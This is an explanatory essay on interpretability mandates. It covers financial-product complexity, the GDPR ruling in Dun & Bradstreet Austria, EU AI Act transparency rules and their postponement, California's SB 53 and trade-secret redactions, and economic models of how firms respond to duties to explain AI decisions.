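### Complex financial products

Banks also design products that customers can't easily understand. These products are only an analogy for AI-produced designs, because people design them, but there is more evidence on whether their complexity is profitable.

In *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), Célérier and Vallée studied about 55,000 structured products that European banks sold to households between 2002 and 2010. A typical product promises a high return if, say, a share index stays above a certain level, and much less if it doesn't. Célérier and Vallée measured complexity by analysing the text of each product's payoff formula, for example by counting its features. Products became more complex over the period. The more complex ones tended to advertise higher best-case returns, and they earned the banks larger mark-ups.

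Complexity may not have caused the larger mark-ups, since a complicated product can cost more to design and hedge. Later research by the same two economists with Calvet and Sodini found that structured products encouraged cautious Swedish households to invest more in shares, which raised their returns. Still, the European evidence suggests that banks can profit when customers don't fully understand what they are buying. The banks themselves had to understand the products well enough to price them and limit their own risk.

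*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2010) shows how a seller can also hide a flaw in a product whose structure is entirely public. A bank might have 1,000 pools of loans, know that some are bad, and sell derivatives that each depend on a mixture of pools. An honest bank mixes the pools at random, so every derivative gets a similar share of the bad ones. A dishonest bank puts too many bad pools into a few derivatives and sells those at full price.

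Buyers can see which pools are in which derivative, but not which pools are bad. They could catch the bank by looking for a group of derivatives that share suspiciously many pools. This is like searching a large random network, in which lines join each derivative to its pools, for an unusually dense cluster of lines. Arora and colleagues assume that no computer can find such a cluster in a reasonable time when the network is large and the bank has hidden the cluster carefully. If they are right, even a perfectly rational buyer with all the public information can't tell the bad derivatives from the good ones.

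Nobody has proved that assumption, and two complexity theory results from October 2026 did not settle it. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis and no longer have that support, including some about finding dense clusters in the hardest possible networks. Arora and colleagues assume that finding such clusters is hard in typical random networks, which is a separate claim, so the refutation doesn't overturn it. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes the other result, an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released the same month.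 That proof also concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't establish the assumption.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is still a reason to be less confident that the hidden cluster problem is hard. People believed both largely because nobody had found a fast enough algorithm. Real derivatives also involve limited numbers of loans, so a determined buyer might find the cluster even if the problem is hard in general.

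The dishonest bank knows where it put the bad pools, so here too an explanation exists but is kept secret. Buyers could protect themselves without solving the puzzle by insisting that the bank first publish its list of pools and then assign them to derivatives by public lottery.

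## What interpretability mandates require and exempt

American lenders' duty to give reasons is an interpretability mandate, a legal duty to explain an AI system or its outputs. These duties differ in what they cover. If a phone company turns down a customer, she may have a right to know what counted against her, but not how the company trained its model. An AI developer may have to publish how it tests for dangerous abilities without having to explain any particular answer its model gives. The duties also differ in who receives the explanation, which may be the person affected, a regulator or the public.

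| Rule | What the firm must explain | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A fully automated decision about a person | That person | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A high-risk system's role in a decision about a person, and the decision's main elements | That person | In force since August 2026, but perhaps not yet usable |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | How to interpret and use a high-risk system's output | The business using the system | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
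| EU AI Act, Article 75a | The AI system, if the regulator orders it | The EU's AI Office | In force since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's safety practices | The public, with some reports to the state | In force since January 2026 |

### The Austrian phone contract

Article 15 of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them solely by automated means. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, settled much of the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

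A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had said only that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good.

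An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019. The agency still told CK nothing new, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again. This time the court appointed an expert, who said CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure EU law required.

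The Court of Justice reasoned roughly as follows.

1. People have a right to contest automated decisions, and they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons. Article 15 therefore gives them a genuine right to an explanation of the result.
2. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used.
3. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
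4. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining.
5. For a credit profile, it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.
6. If the company believes that the explanation contains a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.
7. A country can't decide that balance in advance, so Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets defeat the right of access.

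The third step is better for companies than the expert's list, because a phone customer may have no use for a formula that would help a rival. The fifth step describes a counterfactual explanation, which a company can give even if it doesn't know why the model works. But the explanation has to match what the company did, so Dun & Bradstreet had to account for the difference between the good score it showed CK and the assessment that lost her the contract.

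A company might try to avoid the rule by having a person approve each decision, because the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The court had already limited this option in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The European Commission has since proposed amendments to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that these are not yet law, and Freshfields expects agreement on them in the first half of 2027.

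### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in the Act's Annex III, includes AI for employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the supplier of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the business that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier's instructions must state how accurate the system is and any known circumstances in which it could endanger people's health, safety or rights. But they must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a supplier could argue that this requirement doesn't apply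 to a system with no such ability. A deployer could also interpret a system's output without knowing the reasons for it. For example, a bank might know that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of repayment, and how often such predictions are wrong, but not why a particular applicant scored 0.8.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives affected people their own right to an explanation. If a deployer bases a significant decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one applies even when the decision isn't fully automated. The law firm Steptoe points out that it excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and electricity supply. The right also applies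 only where no other EU law provides the same one. BEUC, Europe's main consumer organisation, warns in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without official guidelines the right could become a formality, and wants deployers that refuse an explanation to have to say why.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, which therefore took effect on 2 August 2026, the date the Austrian Social Ministry (2025) had given in a consumer manual.

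It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already names credit assessment. No court appears to have decided the point.

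The Act will cover most high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their designs later change significantly, and this exemption extends to new copies of the same model. A vendor could start selling an opaque credit model in 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years, though lenders that used it would still have to comply with the GDPR. Systems intended for public authorities must comply with the Act by August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

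The omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act. The office can now order certain companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. Its powers mainly cover systems whose supplier also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Officials can question staff during an inspection, and the company may face daily penalties until it gives correct and complete answers.

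### California's law on frontier developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers how developers manage the most serious risks. It took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions to follow, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers". Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes these as companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

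Large developers must publish a framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. These include risks from models they use only internally, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or sooner if someone may die or be injured (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and send it summaries of their internal risk assessments, by default every quarter (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). The public can't obtain these reports through California's public records law.

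A developer can do all of this without explaining why its model gives any particular answer. It has to describe its tests and safeguards truthfully, but it can do that without understanding how the model works internally.

### Who decides what is secret

Both the GDPR and SB 53 protect trade secrets, but they differ in who judges a claim. Under the GDPR, an authority or court sees the disputed information before deciding what to release, and the authority's staff must keep it confidential. SB 53 leaves the first decision to the developer. Kilpatrick Townsend says developers may redact their public documents only as far as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and justify the removal. According to LexBlog, they must also keep the unredacted version for at least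 five years.

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) criticised this approach two weeks before California's governor signed the bill. It discussed draft laws in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois, all of which let developers redact trade secrets without any set process for checking their claims. The definition of a trade secret is so broad that even the fact that a company is pursuing some capability could qualify. Companies therefore have an incentive to claim trade secrecy even when their case is weak.

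Even a valid trade-secret claim can defeat the purpose of the law. Hattingh imagines a developer with an efficient new safety test that rivals could copy if they knew its basic premise. The developer could lawfully redact the whole description, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good. He proposes barring developers from redacting trade secrets that the public needs to know to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, and letting the state's attorney general contest redactions.

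California's draft was the only one of the four that did not let the attorney general ask for the unredacted document. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state could punish a developer whose redactions created a false impression. But an official would first need a reason to suspect this, and the evidence might be in the redacted text.

Hattingh also worries that generous exemptions now will be hard to withdraw. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and trade secrets count as property. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that publishing pesticide data Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency could be a taking, but only if the company had submitted the data under a promise of confidentiality. In 2002 a lower court protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists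 even though nobody had explicitly promised to keep them secret. If states let AI developers hide every trade secret today, developers could later argue that they had invested on that understanding.

The law firm Baker Botts draws a different lesson from the Monsanto case in *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, warning companies not to assume that a federal agency will protect the secrets they submit without a law or an explicit assurance to that effect. Firms therefore have some reason to fear giving an explanation even to a regulator alone.

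In *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, Villasenor (2025), a professor of law and engineering at UCLA, argues against broad disclosure rules. He told a congressional subcommittee that they would force American companies to reveal what sets them apart from competitors. He objects most to rules that require details of a system's inner workings before there is any sign of a flaw. He adds that foreign governments may care less than American ones about the damage to American firms.

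Villasenor is also concerned about espionage. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have required companies to tell the government how they protected the weights of certain large models and where their large computing clusters were. Villasenor argues that hackers working for foreign states would have quickly targeted the database holding this information and probably breached it, as they had breached federal databases before. They could then have used what they learned to break into the companies.

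The espionage argument is strong for security measures and model weights, but much weaker for a letter telling an applicant why a lender refused her. Hattingh would let developers keep redacting details that threaten security, and suggests that the law could expressly exempt weights. Hattingh and Villasenor disagree more sharply about safety tests, which may be commercially valuable but not dangerous to publish. Villasenor's warning also applies to Hattingh's remedy, because an attorney general who collected every redacted passage would hold a file worth stealing. Inspecting the passages at the company's offices instead would reduce that risk.

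Villasenor says trade secrets should not be "a shield to sidestep liability", and that courts can examine a system under orders that keep the details confidential. He also thinks trade secret law protects an algorithm that none of its owner's employees understand. If he is right, a company could claim the exemption for an unexplainable model's weights, but it would still have no explanation to give someone entitled to one.

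### Products that an AI designed

None of these rules generally requires a company to explain a chip or a molecule just because an AI designed it. The GDPR and most of Annex III cover decisions about people. The AI Act's product rules apply when an AI system is itself the product or serves as a safety component in one. An AI-designed filter in a car's radar is a piece of metal with no AI in it. The software that designed it stays with the chip company, and Annex III lists neither chip design nor share trading.

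Drug discovery has a further exemption, because the Act excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. Lawyers may argue about whether a commercial drug company's tools qualify. Even if they don't, Article 13 applies only to tools that fall into one of the high-risk groups. Regulators judge the resulting drug mainly by its laboratory and clinical results.

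The omnibus narrowed the product rules slightly. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the omnibus's preamble, AI that only optimises performance doesn't have a safety function. The EU also moved machinery out of the Act's main product rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028.

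This gap has exceptions. If a heart implant contains a neural network that decides when to deliver a shock, the network may be a high-risk system that doctors must be able to interpret. That would help them understand the network's decisions, but not the layout of the chip it runs on. EU medical device law goes a little further, requiring the maker's technical file to set out the device's principles of operation and mode of action. The maker could probably meet this requirement by describing how the implant works as a whole, without explaining every circuit, unless an unexplained circuit made the treatment work.

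SB 53 could apply if the chip or drug company used a frontier model, but the law's duties fall on the model's developer and concern catastrophic risks. The AI Office might order explanations of a design tool if the same company built both the tool and its underlying model. But the office checks compliance with the AI Act, which imposes few requirements on such a tool. For most AI-designed products, a judge hearing an injury case may be the first person with the legal power to demand an explanation.

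### When there is no explanation to give

The GDPR makes no exception for a model that nobody understands. A company that can't explain an automated decision breaks the law, and authorities can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is more. They can also order it to stop using people's data for such decisions. But a lender with an opaque model can usually run it again with different inputs and find, for example, that an income €3,000 higher would have changed the result. The Court of Justice has said that this kind of explanation may be enough. So under the GDPR, a company can use a model it doesn't understand as long as it can say what would have changed the decision. American lenders also can't use their own lack of understanding of a model as an excuse for failing to explain a decision.

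The AI Act is less demanding. From December 2027, a supplier may not sell a new high-risk credit model whose output lenders can't interpret, but an opaque model with clear instructions and reliable error rates could well comply. Article 86 makes no exception for a bank that doesn't know how a score was produced, but the bank might satisfy it by saying how much weight it gave the score and which other facts it considered. If the courts decide that the "main elements" of a decision include the reasons for the score, the bank will have to give reasons that only its vendor knows, or that nobody knows.

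Under the GDPR, a lender that can't explain why its model rejected an applicant is in a riskier position than one that has an explanation and wants to keep it confidential. A lender that calls the reason a trade secret has to show it to the authority, which may let the lender withhold some details from the applicant but shouldn't let it withhold everything. A lender that says nobody knows the reason has no secret for the authority to protect, so it must find an adequate explanation or lose the case.

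The first lender may have a particular reason to ask. Otto and colleagues showed that an exact counterfactual can reveal a simple model, so the kind of explanation that most easily satisfies the court is also one of the most useful to a rival.

In California, a developer is at much less of a disadvantage if it doesn't understand its model. SB 53 requires it to assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe, but not to find out what inside the model makes that possible. If it does find out and includes the explanation in its framework, it must publish the explanation or justify redacting it. A court might later order it to produce the unredacted copy, which a developer that never looked would not have. The developer must still be honest about how well it understands the model, since overstating this could count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

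## How firms would respond to an interpretability mandate

A lender required to explain its model could replace it with one that people can understand, or get better at explaining the one it has. It could also send out uninformative explanations, call the real explanation a trade secret, say that none exists, or stop lending. Its choice will depend partly on whether it fears rivals or lawsuits more, and partly on whether anyone checks that it complies.

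### Complying, stalling and leaving

Switching to an interpretable model suits a firm that worries about liability, since applicants can sue a lender that gives them the wrong reasons for its decision. But fear of copying discourages the switch, because simple models are the easiest to rebuild from their explanations. The best evidence that firms do switch comes from American credit. Equifax's restricted neural network is one example, and *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports that Experian has also worked on AI models whose reasons are easier to audit.

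A firm that keeps its opaque model can invest in better ways of explaining it. Liability also encourages this investment, but a firm that fears leaks as well will prefer explanations that help customers without helping rivals, like FICO's short lists of factors. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* credits the GDPR with part of the surge in research on explaining AI, and its title suggests one way a firm might make money from explanations it has to give. The surge shows that a mandate can increase the supply of explanation methods, but not that firms understand their models any better.

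Uninformative explanations protect a firm because they contain nothing for rivals to copy or plaintiffs to quote in court. Dun & Bradstreet gave the Austrian phone customer such an explanation. Mohammadi and colleagues mention a Facebook notice that gave three reasons for showing somebody an advertisement, although the model probably used dozens. Google told users only that an advertisement reflected their current search terms. Neither example proves bad faith, since most people may not want a longer answer. But vague explanations take little effort to write, and they are probably the most likely response wherever nobody tests them.

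Firms claim secrecy mainly because they fear leaks, and there is plenty of evidence of such claims, including the Dun & Bradstreet and COMPAS cases. They often add that people would game the system if they knew how it worked. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that gaming is a serious risk only when the model relies on a loose proxy for what it is meant to measure and people can easily change that proxy without becoming better qualified. A charity looking for devoted staff could be fooled if it counted ten hours of volunteering, but hardly if it required ten hours a week for five years. A firm that worries about gaming may therefore be admitting that its model measures the wrong thing.

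A firm that claims no explanation exists can avoid having to disclose one and can deny that it knew about a flaw. Cofone and Strandburg warn that designers may deliberately choose opaque systems for jobs that transparent ones could do nearly as well. This prediction is based on incentives rather than a documented case. The strategy works only where the law accepts ignorance as an excuse, which the GDPR and American credit law do not.

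A firm will leave the market if complying costs more than the business is worth. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for decades and still lend, but that duty is light. Lamarr Institute's *Explanation good, all good?* says that nobody, expert or not, can currently make a black-box model fully transparent, so a rule demanding this would exclude complex AI. Even then, firms would not necessarily have to leave the market. A lender could go back to a scorecard, and a chip company to conventional layouts.

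### A model in which explanations are a selling point

Mohammadi and colleagues use game theory to ask what happens when two firms compete and a policymaker decides how much they must explain. A customer's benefit from buying is

benefit = *V* + *θq* − *p* − *t*(1 − *ξ*)*d*

Here *V* is the product's basic value, *q* its quality and *p* its price. *θ* is how much this customer cares about quality. *ξ* is the share of the AI's decision that the firm explains, from 0 to 1. *d* measures how poorly the firm's style of explanation suits the customer, who might prefer to hear what would change a decision rather than what caused it. *t* is how much a bad fit bothers customers in general. Quality costs a firm *βq*², for a fixed number *β*, and explanations cost nothing.

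The firms' styles of explanation are fixed in advance. The game then runs as follows.

1. The policymaker sets the level of explanation, *ξ*, and aims to maximise the combined benefit to firms and customers.
2. If the rule is optional, each firm decides whether to offer explanations at that level or none at all. If it is mandatory, both must offer them.
3. Both firms choose their quality.
4. Both firms choose their prices, and every customer buys from one of them.

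More explanation directly benefits customers, but it also makes the two firms more alike. If both explain everything, their different styles no longer matter, and they have to compete on price.

In the model, a strict enough mandate can drive both firms out of the market. In an example with invented numbers, two firms have different styles, *t* is 100 and *β* is 1/144. If both must explain 70% of each decision, the model's equations give a price of 30. Each firm sells to half the market, takes in 15, spends 1 on quality and makes a profit of 14. At 90%, the price falls to 10 and the profit to 4. At 99%, the price is 1, so each firm takes in 0.5 and loses money. Both would rather leave, and customers would have nothing to buy.

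Customers in this example gain from every increase until the market collapses, because prices fall and the explanations suit them better. All the harm comes from the collapse, which depends on both firms choosing the same quality, as they do in this part of the model. Real firms in a price war might differentiate their products in some other way before they both gave up. Mohammadi and colleagues also find that a mandate generally leaves society as a whole better off than an optional rule, provided the policymaker requires less than full explanation where necessary.

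The published version, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2025), changes the policymaker's goal to benefiting customers alone and takes the AI's accuracy into account. It finds that flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation. *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers* (Davis), a Carnegie Mellon University summary that uses insurance as its example, reports that customers may prefer partial explanation because it encourages firms to offer better products.

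The 2022 version leaves out all three of the incentives examined so far. Its firms don't worry about lawsuits or court orders, and Mohammadi and colleagues excluded copying because they knew of no case of explanations leading to it in practice. Unregulated firms with different styles of explanation still choose to explain less than they could, because differing from each other lets them charge more. This gives them a separate commercial reason to withhold explanations they have, but not a reason to have none, since in this version they can always explain everything for free.

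The model's weakest assumption is that an explanation is a feature customers enjoy, like a better screen. It also assumes that everybody buys, but a woman whom a lender has turned down isn't a customer and can't reward the lender for a good explanation. If an explanation revealed that the lender penalised women, the model would include her satisfaction at being told but not the value of stopping the discrimination. It also leaves out a patient whose pacemaker contains an unexplained chip that somebody else chose. Including the harm that explanations prevent would strengthen the case for requiring them. The model fits a music recommendation much better than a loan or a medical device.

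### Regulating a complex model through a simple explanation

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, treat explanation as a check on the firm. In their model, a lender may use any algorithm, but its regulator can understand only a simple summary, a linear regression that describes the lender's scores using a few variables, such as past defaults. The regulator sets the weight of each variable, and the lender must choose a model whose summary has those weights.

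The lender's best response is to obey on everything the summary covers and do as it pleases with the rest:

score = part the regulator sees and sets + remainder the lender chooses

The summary's usefulness therefore depends on which variables it includes. Most explanation tools choose the ones that best describe the model's overall behaviour. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator should instead choose the ones that best capture where its interests differ from the lender's. They give the example of a company worried that its hiring model disadvantages women. A college degree may account for most of the differences between applicants' scores, but if career gaps distinguish men from women, the company should ask about the gaps.

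The paper also finds that, when the lender and the regulator want different predictions, this approach beats insisting on a simple model if their disagreement is easier to describe with a few variables than the regulator's ideal model is. A narrow dispute about a complicated prediction meets this condition. If they disagree about nearly everything, a simple model is safer.

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 American credit files. Their complex model used 518 variables, and the explanations used five. They approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%, then compared approval rates for minority and other applicants.

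| Lender's model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, with a general explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted explanation | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

The targeted explanation almost eliminated the approval gap, and the lender still predicted repayment better than with the simple model. But the average gap in scores fell only from 10.1 to 4.0 percentage points, so a lender that used the scores to set interest rates could still have charged minority borrowers more. In a second test, where the regulator cared about losses in a recession, the targeted explanation did only slightly better than the general one.

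A linear formula with five variables is also a weak baseline. The credit studies discussed earlier found that richer interpretable models lose little accuracy, so these results don't establish that lenders need opaque ones. The method also requires the regulator to know in advance which harms it is worried about. That is realistic for discrimination in lending, but much less so for a chip that might fail in a way nobody has imagined.

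### Why it matters who chooses the explanation

In Blattner and colleagues' scheme, the regulator decides what the explanation must cover. If the firm chooses the method, a post-hoc explanation is weak evidence that its model is sound, because different methods, or the same method with different settings, can give different answers about the same model. The firm could try several and submit the most flattering explanation without lying, and the regulator would learn very little from it.

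A lending model might use postcodes as a stand-in for race, and each of ten explanation methods might have a 30% chance of missing this. A regulator that picks one method will miss the problem 30% of the time. A lender that tries all ten has a 97% chance of finding at least one that misses it, if the methods fail independently. Similar methods will tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but the lender would still have an advantage.

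A lender that knows the explanation method in advance can also adjust its model until the explanation looks right, as the lender in Blattner and colleagues' paper does. An honest lender can fool itself in a similar way by choosing the method whose results seem most sensible.

Regulators can choose the explanation method after the firm has fixed its model, and apply it to data the firm hasn't seen. They can also test whether the explanation makes correct predictions. If a lender says that low income was the main reason for a refusal, raising the income and running the model again should change the score. For this test, regulators need permission to run the model but not a copy of its weights, so the risk of a leak is small.

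### Using a firm's errors to decide what it must disclose

Cofone and Strandburg describe firms that make important decisions about people as imperfect agents of the public. They are agents because the law expects them to serve public aims such as fair treatment. But a lender, for example, knows far more about its model than anyone else and bears the cost of improving or disclosing it, while much of the benefit goes to other people. It may therefore put too little effort into accuracy and use secrecy to hide this.

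Outsiders can look for signs of this in a model's error profile, Cofone and Strandburg's term for how often the model makes each kind of mistake for each group. In this invented example, 10,000 people apply for loans.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Would repay | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Would repay, but refused | 300 (5%) | 375 (25%) |
| Would default | 2,000 | 500 |
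| Would default, but approved | 300 (15%) | 25 (5%) |
| All errors | 600 (7.5%) | 400 (20%) |

The lender can truthfully advertise that its model is right 90% of the time. But among applicants who would repay, those in group B are five times as likely to be refused as those in group A, and most of the applicants who are approved but won't repay are in group A.

Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, these figures would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the lender would have to justify them, perhaps by saying that it has less data on group B. The regulator could then ask where the data came from and how well it represents each group, and demand more disclosure if the answers were poor. A lender that can't produce an error profile would fail the minimum standard, and policymakers might stop it from using the model.

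With disclosure tailored to each audience, the public would see error rates and approval rates, from which competitors could learn nothing useful about how the model works. Applicants could learn what they can act on, while an oversight body could examine details that people might misuse. Cofone and Strandburg think trade secrecy is most justified when a model is accurate for everybody, since somebody probably invested a lot in it. For a very poor model they would usually require extensive disclosure, partly so that competitors can build a better one. Losing secrets to competitors would then be a penalty for having a bad model, and a firm could reduce that risk by improving its model.

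Error profiles are harder to measure than they appear in the table. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate this, for example by reviewing a sample of cases more closely. Outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so they would have to infer it, as Blattner and colleagues did from names and addresses. Unequal errors can also have an innocent cause. If one group repays less often than another, a model whose scores mean the same thing for both will usually make more mistakes of one kind about one of them. The example rules this out because both groups repay at the same rate. In general, an uneven profile is a good reason to investigate a lender, but it is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

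The proposal is designed for decisions about people. For a chip or a molecule, the nearest equivalent would be a record of how often the product fails and under what conditions.

### Four kinds of mandate

The table compares four possible rules. Its entries are predictions based on the arguments so far, since nobody has tested these rules against one another.

| Rule | Fear of leaks | Fear of compelled disclosure | Liability | Likely response |
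|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain to the public | Rises sharply | Rises if "nobody knows" is an accepted answer | Rises, because claimants can quote the explanation | Vague explanations and secrecy claims |
| Explain to a regulator in confidence | Rises a little | Rises if courts can obtain the regulator's file | Rises unless the law limits use of the file | Fuller explanations, by methods that flatter the firm |
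| Presume fault if there is no explanation | Changes little if courts keep the explanation confidential | Falls, because having nothing to produce now hurts | Reverses, because ignorance becomes expensive | More spending on explanations, or on insurance |
| Test performance only | Stays the same | Stays the same for explanations, but covers test results | Rises for known failures | Better testing of designs that stay unexplained |

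A duty to explain designs publicly is the kind of mandate most likely to backfire. If the law lets a firm answer that nobody knows how its design works, the firm can protect itself by never finding out. If the law rejects that answer, the firm has to find an explanation, but will want it to be as uninformative as the law allows.

If firms explain their designs to the regulator in confidence, they avoid most of the risk from rivals, although hackers might steal the regulator's files. Claimants could still use the explanations in lawsuits. Lawmakers could prevent this, which would encourage firms to be candid but leave injured people with less evidence.

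A presumption of fault is the most direct way to make ignorance less profitable. In the earlier example of a part with a hidden defect, ignorance stopped being profitable once an injured person had a good enough chance of winning in court, and a presumption would raise that chance. But the rule would be unfair to the maker of a safe implant that nobody can explain, and it would reward explanations that merely sound convincing. Courts could reduce both problems by accepting thorough test results as a defence and by checking whether an explanation makes correct predictions.

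Performance tests suit chips and drugs, because a test can find a failure whether or not anyone understands it. But tests don't stop a firm from avoiding explanations, and they can miss conditions that nobody thought to include. Blattner and colleagues point out that waiting for real-world results is slow, and that a regulator may not be able to tell a bad choice from bad luck. A lender with many defaults may have used a reckless model or just been hit by a recession. For lending, it would be sensible to combine published error rates with targeted explanations to the regulator. For physical products, regulators could sensibly combine mandatory testing with a presumption of fault that firms can rebut with good test results.

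### Whether customers will pay for explanations

Firms would need less legal pressure to explain their models' outputs if explanations made money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that they could. Businesses keep AI out of some high-stakes work because they can't set limits on its mistakes, and laws requiring explainable decisions hinder its use in areas such as mortgage lending. A developer that understood how its models work internally could sell to these customers, and Amodei said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage.

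If he is right, opacity reduces a developer's sales. His mortgage example also shows that a mandate can create the market. The argument is weaker for a company that sells finished chips, because its customers can test them and may not care how they work.

The evidence since then is mixed. The 2026 survey of British financial firms suggests that some vendors lose business because of opacity. Anthropic's monitors are evidence that the company has a use for interpretability research, but not that customers pay for it. Chan's second experiment suggests that buyers may pay too little even for explanations that would help them.

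Mohammadi and colleagues quote a market research firm that valued the market for software that explains AI at $4.4 billion in 2021 and expected it to reach $21 billion by 2030. These figures don't separate customers who want to understand their models from those who need something to show a regulator. A vendor could test whether customers want explanations for their own use by offering the same model with and without an explanation, at different prices, to customers who have no legal duty to give one.
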